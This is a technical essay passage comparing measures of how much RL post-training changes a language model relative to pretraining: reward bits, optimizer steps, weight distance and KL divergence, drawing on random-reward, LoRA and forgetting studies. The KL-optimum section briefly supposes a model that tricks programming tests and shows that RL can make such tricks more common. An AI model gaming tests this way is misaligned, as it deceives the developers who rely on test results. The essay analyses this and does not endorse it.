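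Random rewards can test this. If a coin toss decides each score, the scores contain no information about which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger statement that replacing the answer key with any other key would not change the probability of any possible training run. Each toss still carries up to one bit that the weights can record, but that bit is only about the coin. If a model's gains in mathematics could come only from information in the scores, random rewards should produce no gains.

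### The random-reward experiments

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
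| Majority vote | The initial model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

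Shao and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, or nearly half the gain.

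The model could also make much of the same improvement without any training. When Shao and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt with no useful content scored 19.4 points higher than the default prompt. A few words were enough to produce the better behavior, which fits Millidge's view that a pretrained model can need only a few bits of information to make a large gain.

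It is less clear how random scores could favor code. GRPO's advantages average zero, and with random scores they don't depend on the answer, so the updates should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping prevents this. Suppose the algorithm stops rewarding any increase of more than 20% in a token's probability. A token at 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping therefore blocks more of the increases for rare tokens, so habits that are already common become more common. When the researchers removed clipping, the improvement was no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by chance.

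They also varied the probability that a rollout earned a 1. Even at 0.1%, where each score carried about 0.011 bits compared with one bit for a fair coin, the model eventually improved by a similar amount. Only a probability of zero, which produces no updates, left the model unchanged. The amount of information in the scores, even counting information about the coin, was a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changed.

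### The dispute over the gains

Part of the improvement from RL may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated how well their models did before RL training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template sharply lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models. Some of the apparent progress in mathematics could therefore come from the model adapting to the template.

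Wu and colleagues also found strong evidence that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. They also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

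Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. That would explain where the correct answers came from, but not how rewards that carry no information led the model to retrieve them. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so they rejected contamination as a full explanation. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most answers right, so it is more likely to improve. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to evaluation artifacts.

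The dispute remains open. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and notes that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Shao and colleagues themselves state in the February 2026 revision of their paper that large gains on Qwen can arise without any real improvement in capability. The dispute matters less for the choice of unit, because a model that starts to write code in nearly every answer has changed its behavior whether or not it has become better at mathematics.

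The most informative experiment here is by Mao and colleagues, who used synthetic arithmetic problems to reduce the risk of contamination. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Training with random rewards improved the earlier version by an average of 4.3 percentage points and the later one by 26.8. The effect was erratic. Half of the later version's eight runs produced most of its gain, and the average change for each of twelve versions from this stage ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

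Mao and colleagues also report the best result among many runs, which should be read with some caution. Picking the best of 32 runs by its test score can reintroduce up to five bits of information about correctness, since log₂ 32 = 5. This selection doesn't affect the average gains.

They then trained both versions on the same stored rollouts with the same random scores, 16 times each. On rollouts written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. On rollouts written by the earlier version, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. The two models had the same architecture and parameter count, so the rollouts, tokens, optimizer steps, update compute and bits of reward were equal in each comparison. The difference came from the model's state before RL began, which none of those units measures.

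## Optimizer steps and the distance the weights move

RL made up 4.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training when measured in optimizer steps, the largest share among the measures compared. A step count doesn't show how far the weights moved, because steps differ in length and many can cancel each other out. Steps still seem a natural unit because the weights change only when the optimizer takes one.

### How far one step moves a weight

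Developers train almost all large language models with an optimizer called Adam or a close variant such as AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v. The size of the change in the weight is

|Δw| = η × |m| / √v

where η is the learning rate. If the gradient stays at 0.001 for many steps, both m and √v approach 0.001, and the weight moves by η. If the gradient stays at 0.000001, the ratio is again 1 and the weight moves just as far. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which simply multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, the first weight would move 1,000 times as far as the second.

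Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove an upper limit for a step late in training:

|Δw| ≤ η × √((1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂))

β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the two averages. DeepSeek's values of 0.9 and 0.95 limit a step to 1.41η. The defaults in PyTorch, a common training library, raise the limit to 10η, but real steps rarely come close. Even an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones produced steps of at most 6.57η.

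Steps can also be shorter than the learning rate η. If a weight's gradient changes sign at random, the positive and negative values partly cancel in m but not in v. With β₁ = 0.9, |m|/√v is then typically √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23. Most steps should therefore be between about a quarter of η and η. These figures leave out weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Adam moves the weights even after a batch in which every rollout passes, because its running averages still contain earlier gradients. A step count therefore includes steps where the batch produced no new reward gradient.

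Since the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate, it makes sense to multiply the number of steps by the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky say typical RL learning rates are 100 to 1,000 times lower than those of pretraining, and their own RL runs became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. For R1-Zero, weighting steps by learning rate reduced RL's share to 0.07%.

A published RL step count may differ from the number of optimizer steps. In *The Path Not Taken*, each RL step generates one batch of rollouts and then updates the weights four times, so a run of 300 steps contains 1,200 optimizer steps.

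### Path length and net distance

The number of optimizer steps times the learning rate gives a rough upper limit on a weight's path length, which is the total distance the weight travels, including reversals. The weight's net distance is how far it ends up from where it started.

For R1-Zero, the learning rates add up to 0.031. A weight that moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step would end up 0.031 from its starting value. If the direction were random each time, the net distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps:

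3 × 10⁻⁶ × √10,400 ≈ 0.0003

The same calculation for pretraining gives 44 if every step points the same way and about 0.1 if the directions are random. RL's net distance as a share of pretraining's could then be any of the following:

| | Pretraining steps aligned | Pretraining steps random |
|---|---|---|
| RL steps aligned | 0.07% | 32% |
| RL steps random | 0.0007% | 0.3% |

The left column is unrealistic. In five finished models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, the median weight had a magnitude between 0.010 and 0.018, so nearly all of the path that pretraining allows must cancel out. The ratio of net distances depends on how much of RL's path also cancels, which a step count doesn't measure.

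Individual RL steps are very noisy. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction of each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Over a whole run, however, the weights seem to follow a nearly straight line. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that both the weights and the outputs change linearly, and attributes this to a steady drift that remains after the noise averages out. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) finds a single direction for each weight matrix along which progress is nearly linear, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

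These results are compatible with noisy gradients. Suppose 5% of each step points in a constant direction and the rest is random. After 10,000 steps, the constant part adds up to 500 step lengths and the random part to about 100. The path is 10,000 step lengths long, but the net distance is about 510.

If the drift is steady, the number of steps indicates net distance fairly well within one run, but not between runs. *Linear Dynamics* extrapolates later weights from earlier ones along the straight line. It alternates these predictions with ordinary training and matches the performance of RL with less compute. A developer could therefore reach similar weights in far fewer steps.

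### Ways to measure net distance

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix before and after training. Researchers use several measures of its size:

- The relative L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, divided by the same quantity for the original weights.
- The spectral norm is the length of the longest output that ΔW can produce from an input vector of length 1.
- The Fisher-weighted norm is √(ΔᵀFΔ), where Δ lists all the changes and the matrix F describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small move in each direction.
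- The share of weights changed counts every weight that differs, however slightly.
- The rank is the number of independent directions in which ΔW can change the layer's output.

They can disagree completely. Each of these changes to a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has an L2 norm of 1:

| Change | Spectral norm | Share of weights changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight by 1 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1 |
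| Every weight by +0.001 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Every weight by 0.001, with random signs | about 0.06 | 100% | almost certainly 1,000 |
| Only the weights on the diagonal, by 0.032 each | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The Fisher-weighted norm is missing from the table because it depends on the rest of the model. For small changes, half its square approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models. *The Path Not Taken* uses this relationship to show how a limit on KL divergence limits the movement of the weights. If the divergence is at most K and F is at least μ in every direction the update uses, then approximately

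‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

For example, with K = 0.005 nats, the weights can move at most 0.1 in a direction where μ is 1, but up to 10 where μ is 0.0001. The same change in the model's output can therefore correspond to weight distances that differ by a factor of 100.

### From random initialization to the base model

The natural comparison for the ratio argument is between the distance from random initialization to the base model and the distance from the base model to the RL model. Measurements of both on the same model are hard to find. The best-known study of RL's weight changes, by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), compares only checkpoints before and after SFT or RL.

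A rough estimate is still possible. DeepSeek-V3's weights had a typical size of 0.006 at the start of pretraining. Suppose they grew to 0.012, which would be in line with the models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined. If the final weights bear no relation to the starting ones, the typical distance is

√(0.006² + 0.012²) ≈ 0.0134

or 1.12 times the final size. The relative changes of 0.0006 to 0.0015 from RL on other base models would be 0.05% to 0.13% of this distance. Even if every weight had simply doubled during pretraining, RL's share would be at most 0.3%. The estimate combines figures from different models, so only its order of magnitude means much.

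### Whether movement matches information

R1-Zero's figures don't support Byrnes's inference that RL's share of the change in the weights should match its share of the information. The rewards carried at most 0.000016% as much information as the pretraining text, but RL's learning-rate-weighted steps came to 0.07% of pretraining's, a share more than 4,000 times as large. The estimate of net distance gives a similar gap. Byrnes allowed for different learning rates, but RL's rate was lower, which narrowed the gap. With equal rates, the 0.07% would have been about 4%.

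Adam is a large part of the explanation, because its step length hardly depends on the size of the gradient. At the same learning rate, an update based on 512 pass-or-fail scores can move the weights about as far as one based on millions of tokens of text.

*Do We Need Adam?* tests this more directly by changing the optimizer while keeping the task the same. Mukherjee and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, once with AdamW and once with SGD. The average score on six benchmarks was 55.6% with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights by more than 10⁻⁵, while SGD changed only about 0.01% by that much. Both runs used the same reward and produced models that performed about equally well, so the information in the reward can hardly explain why AdamW changed several hundred times as many weights.

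Two further runs suggest that the division by √v is the main cause. An optimizer that kept this division but dropped the average m changed 13.5% of the weights. One that kept an average of past gradients but dropped the division changed about 0.01%, like plain SGD. These counts don't show how far the changed weights moved, so the total distances may differ less than the counts do. SGD needed a much higher learning rate, so the number of steps times the learning rate can't be compared across optimizers.

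How many weights change also depends on the source of the training text, whether or not the method counts as RL. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own successful answers and found 91.2% of the weights unchanged, about as many as after RL. They also examined models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which they class as RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. When the pairs were unlike the model's own writing, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same.

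### Why most weights appear unchanged

Across ten models, Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. They then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models had 90.5% and 94.0% of their weights within 10⁻⁵ of those from the first runs, and all of them within 10⁻⁴. One new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for its counterpart from the first run. These results suggest that RL needs to update only a small part of the network.

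But much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding to bfloat16, whose values are coarsely spaced. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 4 × 10⁻⁵ before its rounded value changes. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, that takes about 13 steps in the same direction. In their experiments on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value. Training software normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so small changes can add up and later change the rounded values.

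Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. *The Path Not Taken* removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate instead, so that more changes were large enough to survive rounding.

The share of weights changed is therefore a poor measure of RL's influence, because it depends on the number format, the learning rate and the length of the run. In *The Path Not Taken*, RL left 91.7% of the weights unchanged in a 30-billion-parameter model, but only 36.3% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 3,000 steps. Small changes to billions of weights can also have a large combined effect, so RL may have changed R1-Zero substantially even though 86% of its weights stayed the same.

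### Where the changes fall

Different RL runs tend to change the same weights, and rounding doesn't explain why. *The Path Not Taken* compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For any two runs, it divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that either had changed. In one typical layer, the result was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

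To find out which weights these were, the study identified each matrix's "principal weights", the largest entries in an approximation of the matrix that keeps only its few strongest directions. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights badly damages reasoning. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and small weights more often. Rounding helps explain why small weights changed more often, because they need less movement to reach a new rounded value. RL also barely altered the strongest directions, whereas SFT rotated them considerably. The same pattern appeared in models trained as agents and in models trained on human preferences.

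The study then restricted RL to chosen weights. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the worst results. Training only the weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, came close to full training in both accuracy and KL divergence from the base model. So two updates of equal length can have very different effects depending on which weights they change. If SFT moves the more sensitive weights and RL mostly avoids them, comparing the L2 norms of their updates will overstate RL's effect relative to SFT's.

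### Rank-1 and 13-parameter training

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the weight changes had full rank under every training method they tried, and Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) measured ranks above 99% of the maximum in four models trained with RL or preference methods. These results could suggest that RL needs a complicated change to every matrix.

Training with adapters shows that it often doesn't. LoRA, the kind of adapter that Schulman tested, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices A and B instead:

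W′ = W + AB

If A has one column and B has one row, the change has rank 1. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), this leaves about 2.5 million trainable parameters for Qwen2.5-7B, or 0.03% of the full model. Even at rank 1, Schulman's adapters could match full training in RL. *The Path Not Taken* suggests that this works because RL needs only small changes outside the strongest directions, which a simple adapter can approximate. Adapters built to train the strongest directions gave no clear benefit and often caused training to collapse at higher learning rates. The rank of the change from full training is therefore a poor guide to the rank the task requires.

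Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix into its strongest directions and combines them through a few fixed random matrices. It trains only the numbers that set the strength of each random matrix, and many weight matrices share the same numbers:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, the P matrices are random, and only the v values change during training. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with both GRPO and SFT:

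| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, compared with about 15 billion bytes for the full model. Those 26 bytes can store 208 bits, far fewer than the 90,000 bits that the run's pass-or-fail scores could have carried. Morris and colleagues say SFT needs more parameters because it also has to absorb the irrelevant details of the example answers, which is similar to Millidge's explanation of RL's efficiency.

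Training 13 parameters on difficult mathematics problems raised the average score on six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Full training reached 55.2%, so training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

Part of the rise from 76% may come from learning the test's format, because the same untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K in the second set of tests, which followed another team's setup. The experiments also covered only mathematics, and Llama models typically needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They also cite Wu and colleagues on Qwen's possible exposure to similar problems.

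The experiment shows how few directions are enough to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the weights moved only a short distance in those directions. Each of the 13 numbers can change many weights at once, and it can take a large value. *How Low Can You Go* calculates that, in its version of TinyLoRA, one Adam step changes the trainable part of each matrix by about η × r × √u, where η is the learning rate, r is the rank of the change and u is the number of trained parameters. A run with 13 parameters therefore needs a learning rate ten times as high as one with 1,300 to move the weights at the same speed.

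### The case for weight distance and its weaknesses

The main advantage of weight distance is that it doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. A behavioral test can miss a change that appears only in unusual situations, but comparing the weights covers the whole model and doesn't require running it. If the distance is exactly zero, the two models are the same on every possible prompt, which no finite test can establish. The spectral norm of the difference also gives a partial guarantee for small changes, since it limits how much any one layer's response to a given input can change.

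Weights can move a large distance without changing the model's behavior. *The Path Not Taken* includes an experiment that rotates two of the matrices in an attention layer so that the rotations cancel and the layer computes exactly the same function as before. For a random rotation, the relative L2 change in each of these matrices is about √2, or 1.4, which is roughly 1,000 times the relative change in typical RL runs.

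A more serious problem for the ratio argument is that a change can be small by every simple measure and still affect behavior a great deal if it lies in a sensitive direction. Researchers have shifted models' dispositions with rank-1 changes. RL's net distance may well be about a thousandth of pretraining's, but that doesn't mean a thousandth of the model's character comes from RL. Much of pretraining's distance, like much of its bits of selection, goes into learning to write at all, and a far shorter move from there could make the model more or less honest.

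The Fisher-weighted norm partly solves this problem by giving more weight to sensitive directions. But computing F requires a set of inputs, so the measure again depends on a choice of prompts. It also relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it can't measure the distance from random initialization. In a small image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the norm accounted for only 58% of the variation in how much a model forgot, compared with 96% for KL divergence.

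## KL divergence from the base policy

KL divergence compares two models' output probabilities rather than their weights, so models with very different weights have a divergence of zero if they give every output the same probability. KL also has the best record of predicting the loss of abilities that training didn't target, although experiments from 2026 have weakened that record.

### Two directions

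Suppose the base policy π₀ gives an output y the probability π₀(y), and the RL model π gives it π(y). There are two ways to compare them:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

The first averages over what the RL model writes and the second over what the base policy writes. Both are zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. For example, suppose the base policy answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time:

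| RL model's probability of "no" | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.51 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.10 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 0% | 0.11 nats | infinite |

KL(π‖π₀) is large when the RL model does things the base policy rarely did, and KL(π₀‖π) is large when it stops doing things the base policy did. These are separate worries for the ratio argument, because RL could add behavior that no person would show or remove behavior that people do show.

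Authors use the names for the two directions inconsistently. Shenfeld and colleagues call KL(π₀‖π) the forward divergence, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses that name for KL(π‖π₀). For small changes, the two directions give nearly the same value. If a probability moves from 50% to 52%, both formulas give 0.0008 nats. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) suggests that the two are nearly equal in short, strongly penalized runs but may differ in long ones.

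### Tokens, outputs and prompts

The divergence for a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over outputs sampled from the first policy in the formula. A small divergence per token can therefore add up to a large one over a long output. For example, 0.05 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Both versions also need a set of prompts to average over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on mathematics and measured how far its token probabilities had moved. The KL divergence between the base and RL models was 0.084 on MATH-500 but only 0.019 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The KL between two models is therefore defined only for a specified set of prompts.

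Training programs can't sum the formula over every possible output, so they estimate the divergence from samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a sampled token, ln π − ln π₀. In the second row of the table, a sampled "no" gives 1.61 and a sampled "yes" gives −0.59, which average 0.51. The estimate from a single sample can be negative even though the true divergence never is. Another common estimate, π₀/π − ln(π₀/π) − 1, has the same average and is never negative. It gives 0.81 and 0.21 for the same samples.

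### The penalized objective and its optimum

Many RL algorithms subtract a KL penalty from the reward. For each prompt they maximize

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, show why by rewriting the objective as

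−β × KL(π‖π*) + β ln Z

Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). For a problem that the base policy solves 25% of the time, the results are:

| β | Pass rate at the optimum | KL(π*‖π₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.12 nats |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.47 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 1.38 nats |
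| 0.001 | practically 100% | 1.39 nats |

The last value, ln 4, is the smallest KL divergence from the base policy that a policy can have if it always solves this problem. Lowering the penalty coefficient below about 0.1 hardly changes the optimum here, so DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 would barely limit selection by the reward.

At the optimum, all outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the base policy solves a programming task honestly in 20% of its attempts, tricks the tests in 5% and fails in the other 75%. If tricks get the same reward as honest solutions, the optimum with a small β is 80% honest solutions and 20% tricks. Tricks become four times as common, but the ratio of honest solutions to tricks is unchanged. The divergence is 1.39 nats, and it would be the same if the 5% had been a second honest method.

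Real training doesn't reach this optimum because the network can't adjust each output's probability separately and each update relies on a few samples. Still, the formula shows that the penalty favors changing only how often the model gets each score.

### What changes when the reference policy moves

DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. If each stretch of training reached its optimum, the rewards would accumulate in the exponent, and after k stretches the policy would be

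π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for a single run with a penalty coefficient of β/k. In the example above, two stretches with β = 1 give the same 71% pass rate as one with β = 0.5. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps contain 26 stretches, so in this ideal case the penalty coefficient relative to the original base policy would be 1/26 of the stated one.

The divergences from each stretch don't add up to the total divergence from the original base policy. In the example, the policy moves 0.118 nats in the first stretch and 0.114 in the second, for a sum of 0.232, but its divergence from the base policy is 0.468, about twice as much. A developer who logs only the drift from the current reference can therefore underestimate how far the model has moved.

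*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, explains that a developer might move the reference because the KL penalty can come to dominate the objective as a model improves, which shrinks the updates. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with β = 0.0001, and reset both the reference and the optimizer when scores on held-out problems stalled or fell. After a reset, the model could improve further.

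Other developers have dropped the KL penalty because they think a model has to move away from its base to learn long reasoning. NVIDIA thinks this applies mainly to models without prior SFT, and kept the penalty because its own starting model could already reason at length. *Ring-Zero* (2026) doesn't fit that explanation well. It trained a trillion-parameter model with R1-Zero-style RL, which skips SFT, and training failed when the penalty was removed. Training without the penalty doesn't necessarily cause a large divergence, as the experiments on forgetting show.

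### Reward against KL

KL became a standard way to measure how hard a developer had optimized a model through *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its true score first rose and then fell, even while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d = √KL(π‖π₀), they fitted the true score with simple curves:

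- Best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- RL: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between RL and best-of-n. RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and Gao and his coauthors warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

Later work confirms that the KL divergence needed to reach a given reward varies even within RL. *On a few pitfalls* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found that a stronger penalty gave the same training reward at a lower divergence. So part of the divergence in a weakly penalized run does not increase reward. Researchers have mostly studied whether this extra divergence does any harm by measuring what the model forgets.

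### Pretraining in the same unit

KL can also put a number on pretraining. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the divergence of the base policy from this uniform policy is

KL(base‖uniform) = ln 100,000 − H = 11.5 − H

where H is the base policy's average entropy per token, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next one. For a well-calibrated model, H is about equal to the loss. Ord's typical loss of 3 bits is 2.1 nats, so an entropy of 2 nats is reasonable, and pretraining then moves the policy about 9.5 nats per token. With DeepSeek-V3's lower loss it would be about 10. The opposite direction, KL(uniform‖base), is less useful because it depends mostly on how tiny the probabilities of absurd tokens are.

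Huan and colleagues provide figures to set beside this. They also fine-tuned the same base model on worked solutions from a larger model:

| | MATH-500 | Compared with 9.5 nats | IFEval | Compared with 9.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.084 | 0.9% | 0.019 | 0.2% |
| SFT | 0.372 | 3.9% | 0.283 | 3.0% |

The percentages assume the measurements are in nats. If they are in bits, each percentage is about 30% smaller. The measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model and one mathematics dataset, so a long frontier run could have moved much further from its base policy.

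RL is therefore small compared with pretraining in this unit too, but the comparison is less meaningful than it looks. KL divergences aren't additive, so these percentages aren't shares of a total. Much of the 9.5 nats is also unrelated to character. By Ord's figures, learning token frequencies accounts for 5 of the 13 bits per token that pretraining removes.

The average KL also doesn't show which tokens changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL, SimpleRL and DAPO. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each policy from an equal mixture of the two, so it is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2. On text generated by the RL models, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of tokens for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, which had no KL penalty. Where the policies differed substantially,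 the RL model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three.

One model then wrote each answer, with the other's token swapped in only where the two disagreed strongly. The base model alone solved 8% of the AIME 2024 problems. With about 38 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL version, less than 4% of the text, it solved more than 25%, matching SimpleRL. In the other direction, about 29 tokens from the base model brought SimpleRL back down to 8%. DAPO's larger gains took about 280 tokens to reproduce and 173 to erase.

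RL can thus triple the success rate of a model that usually fails while producing less than 1% of the divergence that pretraining does. The experiment also partly supports Byrnes, because most of what RL selected was already a plausible choice for the base model.

### The forgetting experiments in *RL's Razor*

The best-known evidence for KL as a measure of change comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can in a simulator. They used both SFT and RL for each task, and tried dozens of settings for the language models. The RL runs had a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

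"RL's Razor" measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered common sense, factual knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on these tests. SFT could reach similar performance on the new task, but it forgot much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

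Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute for language models, called ParityMNIST, because testing many possible explanations of forgetting on full language models would have taken too much compute. A three-layer network first learned from 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. It then trained only on the digits, and any answer with the same parity as the digit shown counted as correct, so many different policies could score 100%. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any answer with the right parity. The researchers made about 500 measurements for each method and recorded how much the network forgot about clothing.

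They then fitted a curve to forgetting as a function of each candidate measure. R² is the fraction of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
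| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Activations are the network's internal signals as it processes an input.

SFT and RL fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence, so how far the policy moved mattered more for forgetting than which algorithm moved it. To check this, the researchers ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers. The network then forgot even less than with RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network also matched that network's results.

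These findings concern a tiny image classifier. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for KL and attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. They don't report the same table of rival measures for these models, so the results support KL over weight distance in the small network but leave open whether KL is also the better predictor in a language model.

RL seems to move the model less because it trains on the model's own outputs. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two methods that trained on the model's current outputs with two that trained on fixed text from elsewhere. Both methods using current outputs reached the same accuracy with a smaller divergence, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. The paper also proves that policy-gradient RL converges to the closest policy that always succeeds, but under assumptions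 that don't generally hold for neural networks.

### Chen and colleagues' results

Chen and colleagues also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but their data fit the KL explanation less well. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic game. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other two tasks, plus a set of mathematics problems and two safety tests. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(π₀‖π) and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

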